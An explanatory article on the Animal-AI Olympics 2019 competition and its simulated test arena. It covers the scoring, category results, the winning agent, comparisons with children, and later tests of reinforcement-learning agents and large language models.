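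The maze experiment avoids the confound by using PPO for both agents. Voudouris and colleagues later varied both factors in a task modelled on the operant chamber, a box in which an animal learns to press a lever for food. Their agent had to find and press a button, then collect the food that appeared. They trained agents with PPO and with Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment. They used each algorithm with and without a curriculum that started the agent right in front of the button. All four agents trained for two million steps and took 100 tests.

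PPO never learned to press the button without the curriculum, and although it solved some layouts with it, it still did not do significantly better than an agent acting at random. Dreamer-v3 beat PPO under both kinds of training and did significantly better with the curriculum than without it. Both the algorithm and the curriculum seem to have mattered on this task, although the comparison again used one trained agent per combination.

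### Beyret's part in the work

The team did not publish a breakdown of who designed or programmed what. The most direct description of Beyret's role is in the project's own timeline. According to that timeline, research and development began under Crosby's leadership on 1 January 2019, four months before the public code repository appeared, and Beyret joined that day, "helping to develop" the environment and the competition. This describes a more modest role than first authorship might suggest.

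Other evidence suggests that Beyret did a large share of the engineering. His profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists tools for both halves of the system, since programmers write Unity simulations in C# and the training library is in Python. The competition's instructions gave two Twitter accounts to follow for updates, and one was his. According to the submission record for Beyret and colleagues' paper, he uploaded it on 12 September 2019 and posted a revised version six days later.

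The repositories under his account are harder to interpret. In *AnimalAI-Environment*, the Animal-AI Olympics introduction to the simulator's source code, the team writes as "we" and explains that most of Unity's original code is unchanged. The team released the code a month into the competition because people had asked for it, and warned that they had very limited resources to support it. The repository has only 10 commits (saved sets of changes), so the team probably did most of the work elsewhere and uploaded the result. Its history can't show how much of the code Beyret wrote.

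The project's timeline lists Beyret, with Shanahan, Crosby and Cheke, as an author of *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, which appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in October 2020. The paper is almost certainly the analysis that the European Animal Research Association described the following month without naming the researchers.

Development later moved from his account to Crosby's, where a repository for the next major version, Animal-AI 3, appeared in May 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms. Voudouris and colleagues kept much of the 2019 design in their version, including the arena's size, the nine actions and the penalty for each step, and added buttons, food dispensers and signs.

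## The Animal-AI Olympics: results and later use of the tests

The Animal-AI Olympics was a 2019 competition in which teams trained agents for tests they had never seen. Crosby, Beyret and Halina announced it in a one-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They end by remarking that AI has made great progress on the hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones", meaning problems that animals solve when they look for food. According to LCFI's page on the article, the aim was to compare animals and AI directly.

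### Hidden tests and pass marks

Sixty teams worked on their agents over four months. They could train in any arenas they liked. They knew the name and a short description of each test category, and that the tests would contain only objects from the training software. Teams could submit their agents to a private server, which GoodAI reports ran them on a representative set of 300 problems and returned only a score for each category. Teams therefore couldn't see which tests their agents had failed, though repeated submissions might still have let them tune their agents to those 300 problems.

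Each test has a pass mark, usually set so that the agent has to collect all the food it can get within the time limit. In a radial maze with six arms, for example, the agent passes only if it finds all six pieces. If each piece is a gold ball worth 1, the pass mark can be 5. The penalties for taking steps never total more than 1, so an agent scores less than 5 with five balls and more than 5 if it finds the sixth before time runs out.

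The team's two papers give different totals for the tests. In September 2019, Beyret and colleagues described 300 configurations in 10 categories. In 2020, Crosby and colleagues described 900 tests in 12 categories, made up of 300 tasks with three variants each. The variants differ in small ways, such as where the agent starts, so the 2019 total probably leaves them out.

The 12 categories seem to be a new way of sorting the same 900 tests. Ten equal categories would hold 90 tests each, and four of the 12 (object permanence, numerosity, internal models and generalisation) have exactly 90. The other eight have between 27 and 162 tests each and total 540, the same as six categories of 90. Later papers went back to the ten categories and called them levels.

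### Two of the tests

In the cylinder test, an experimenter puts food inside a transparent tube that lies side-on to the animal. The animal can see the food but can't reach it through the side. It has to resist going straight ahead, move away from the food and enter the tube at one end. The Animal-AI version uses a transparent tunnel, and Crosby and colleagues group it with other detour tasks.

An agent that always heads for the food it sees will fail the detour tests. The organisers wrote a simple agent of this kind as a baseline. It compares the colours on the left and right sides of the camera image, then steers towards food and away from anything harmful. It passed none of the 45 tests.

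The second test, delayed gratification, comes from experiments in which great apes put off taking a bowl of food while a person slowly added more to it. In the arena, a green ball is within easy reach, but touching it ends the episode. Meanwhile, a gold ball rolls towards the agent down a ramp or a pair of rails. Suppose each ball is worth 1 and the limit is 250 steps. An agent that takes the green ball at step 50 scores 1 − 50/250 = 0.8. An agent that waits, takes the gold ball and then reaches the green one at step 175 scores 2 − 175/250 = 1.3. If the pass mark is 1, only the second agent passes.

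### The 2019 scores

The table gives the percentage of tests passed in each category. "Best" and "Mean" are the highest and average scores among the entrants that beat the baseline overall. The best scores in different rows may come from different agents.

| Category | Tests | Baseline | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Y-mazes (a choice of two paths) | 69 | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
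| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Spatial elimination (working out where hidden food must be) | 27 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence (food goes out of sight) | 90 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity (choosing the larger amount) | 90 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
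| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Generalisation (new colours and odd layouts) | 90 | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Internal models (lights go out) | 90 | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

These scores are from agents trained in 2019, mostly with deep reinforcement learning. The best agents were reliable only in the introductory tests and some of the mazes. The best scores were 12 out of 126 tests (9.5 per cent) in tool use and 23 out of 90 (25.6 per cent) in object permanence.

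In support and gravity, the average entrant scored 10 percentage points below the baseline. These tests come from experiments in which an animal watches food fall and has to predict where it will land. Animals often search directly below the point where the food was dropped, even if a sloping pipe has carried it to one side. Crosby and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and found that many instead failed to recognise food in the top half of the camera image. They had probably trained mainly with food on the ground and never learned that a green ball overhead was also food. The baseline did not have this problem because it responds to the colour wherever it appears.

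The mean was also slightly below the baseline in delayed gratification and numerosity. The baseline cannot plan or count, but it passed about a third of the delayed gratification tests and two-fifths of the numerosity tests, so an agent could evidently pass many of these tests without the ability their category is named after.

### How the winner trained

Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr. It used PPO, with one network to process the camera image and a second, an LSTM, to carry information from one step to the next. This gave the agent a form of memory, which the agents in Beyret and colleagues' maze experiment lacked.

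Makoviichuk built training arenas by hand, with some features left random, and trained the agent in them. Makoviichuk then watched how the agent behaved in a separate set of home-made tests, changed the arenas, the algorithm or the reward to correct what had gone wrong, and repeated the process. One change was a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps.

Ramps lead to food in some tests, but the extra reward for climbing also caused problems. In a later study of 40 of the tests, Trrrrr failed two ramp tasks that the runner-up, ironbar, passed. In another task, food had dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for it. Ironbar also failed that task, so the reward for climbing may not fully explain Trrrrr's failure.

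### Generality

Crosby and colleagues calculated each entrant's average score across the categories, leaving out the introductory one, and the standard deviation of its category scores. The standard deviation distinguishes agents with the same average, such as one that is fairly good at everything and one that is excellent at mazes but very poor elsewhere. For the same average, a smaller standard deviation means a more general agent.

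The most specialised agent possible would pass everything in some categories and nothing in the rest. If its average is *m*, written as a fraction, its standard deviation is

*√(m(1 − m))*

The baseline's scores in the table average about 23 per cent over the 11 categories, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With the same average, a completely specialised agent would have a standard deviation of 42 points, and an agent that scored equally in every category would have zero. Crosby and colleagues also drew a line for a "relatively general" agent. The baseline fell close to it, and only Trrrrr and ironbar were on the general side.

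The two best agents were therefore also the most general by this measure. But the measure treats all categories as equally hard. If the tool-use tests are harder than the Y-mazes, an agent equally skilled at both will still score unevenly and look specialised. Correcting for this would require a common scale of difficulty, which Animal-AI lacked.

### Children and agents on the same tests

In 2019, Beyret and colleagues wrote that people scored close to 100 per cent, but they gave no details of who had played. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues tested part of that claim with children aged 6 to 10 in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). Beyret is the third of the paper's seven authors. The paper credits him with helping to provide resources and materials, and lists him as a DeepMind employee by May 2022.

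The researchers chose four tasks at random from each of the ten levels and turned them into an online game. The children watched a two-minute video, practised for as long as they wanted and then played all 40 tasks. They had twice as much time as the agents, to allow for slower reactions. The final comparison included 52 children and 30 agents. It left out 24 other agents that had failed at least half of the four easiest tasks, so it probably overstates how well the agents performed overall.

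On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels, finding food and choosing between rewards, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. The agents Ironbar and Trrrrr each earned about 49 per cent, outscoring roughly a fifth of the children.

Age made little difference to the children's scores. Experience with joystick-controlled games seemed to matter more, which suggests that the game measured some skill at gaming along with common sense. The children also played at home without an investigator, so a parent or older sibling may have helped. And they could learn from one task to the next, which may have given them an advantage on the later levels.

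The original plan was to compare AI with animals, which this study did only indirectly. Voudouris and colleagues describe the children's version as a step towards one that animals could play, perhaps with a joystick or touchscreen.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Comparative psychologists disagree about how much one can infer from an animal's success in a test. The same dispute applies to AI agents, with some extra complications.

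An agent may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, as happened with the falling food. The introductory tests check how an agent deals with each object on its own, but they reveal only the problems their designers thought of. In the falling food case, the researchers found the cause by watching the agents, and they could not have found it from a table of scores.

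An agent can also pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. In a numerosity test, an agent that turns towards the side with more food-coloured pixels may pick the larger pile without comparing numbers. One way to check for this is to change something irrelevant and see whether the agent still succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues looked at two tasks with the same Y-shaped fence. In one, the food was inside the Y and the agent outside, and in the other they had swapped places. Trrrrr passed the first and failed the second, which the researchers take as a sign that agents were using shortcuts instead of a general ability to get round obstacles.

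That conclusion is plausible, but the swap may have made the second task harder, because an agent that starts inside the Y may have to turn away from the food to get out. The results for delayed gratification are more convincing. Ironbar passed one such task and failed another in which the lights went out, while Trrrrr did the reverse. If Trrrrr had learned to wait for a better reward, it is hard to see why it would wait only in the dark.

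The top two agents also did badly in a task with food visible behind a transparent block. They ran into the block and kept pushing forwards. This looks like the mistake the cylinder test is designed to expose, although Trrrrr got round a transparent barrier in another task.

Critics can also object that the tests hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this error "anthropofabulation", which means exaggerating human abilities when comparing people with other species. The children's results partly address the objection, since at least six children passed each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible with the arena's controls.

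But the children did poorly on tool use. In two tasks, they had to use a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a red zone. Voudouris and colleagues point out that human infants can solve a physical version of this problem at about 42 weeks, and gorillas at about 26. The simulated body probably made the tasks hard for a ten-year-old. The agent can't pull, so the player has to face away from the food and push the handle, or reverse into it, and the hook is too big to see all at once. Beyret and colleagues had chosen a simple body to keep clumsiness from affecting the results, but in these tasks it seems to have made players clumsy in a new way. The 2019 tool-use scores may therefore understate what the agents could work out.

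### New agents, new bodies and language models

After the competition, the organisers published all 900 tests. Because anyone could then train on them, the organisers planned a new hidden set. Other researchers have since built much larger collections of tests for the arena, including more than 12,000 on object permanence.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tried the original tests on newer agents in their paper on the later version of the software, published in *Behavior Research Methods* in February 2025. They trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 for 25 million steps each on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, adding the levels one at a time. They then tested both agents on all three variants, so the agents had practised a third of the tests, and the rest were close variations of those.

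Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th in a field of 64 that included the 2019 entrants. A hand-coded agent would have come 27th, an agent acting at random 60th and PPO 61st. The researchers also estimated that the odds of passing a test were about 47 times as high for children as for the random agent, 22 times as high for Trrrrr and ironbar, and 6.5 times as high for Dreamer-v3. If the random agent passed 5 per cent of a group of tests, the others would pass about 71, 54 and 26 per cent.

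Trrrrr also used a form of PPO, so versions of the same algorithm placed first and 61st. Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps, with larger images and in arenas that Makoviichuk kept revising. The later PPO agent trained repeatedly on the same few hundred layouts, which may have taught it less than varied practice would have. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues say longer training and a better curriculum could improve their results, so the ranking is a poor guide to what either algorithm can do.

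In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) replaced the agent's ball-shaped body with a four-legged one with eight joints. They kept the ten test categories and added two, one for learning to reach food at all and one for walking on rough ground. Their software generates tests at random, at difficulties from 0 to 10, and has the agent practise more often on those where its recent rewards have varied most relative to their average. Such variation can mean that the agent is starting to learn a task or forgetting one.

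Legs make the agent more like an animal, but it may then fail a memory test by falling over, a problem the ball was meant to avoid. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz also criticise the original arena for requiring fixed positions, although its configuration files allowed random ones. They published no scores for agents in their version.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested large language models, which learn mainly from text, on the children's 40 tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script of commands to move, turn or think aloud. After the agent carried out the script, the model received a new picture. Each model tried every task three times.

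The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and few on the others. They never did better than the ten best agents from 2019, and they did worse than the children throughout. In a second experiment on the first three levels, the researchers added a worked example to the instructions. The example helped GPT-4o on two levels but made no consistent difference to the models as a group.

Mecattaf and colleagues suggest that the models may lack some of the children's physical common sense, but they also give reasons to doubt that this explains all the failures. A model saw nothing while its script was running, so it could miss food at its side if it turned completely round. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food, went past it and had to start again. To save money, the researchers allowed only 30 scripts per task, which made tasks with many pieces of food especially hard.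 The 2019 agents and the children could adjust their course at every step, and both had practised in the arena.

All three models date from the first half of 2024 and are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores don't indicate how a current model would do. Mecattaf and colleagues proposed letting models control the agent at every step, or first training them on simple navigation, so that a later test would depend less on steering.
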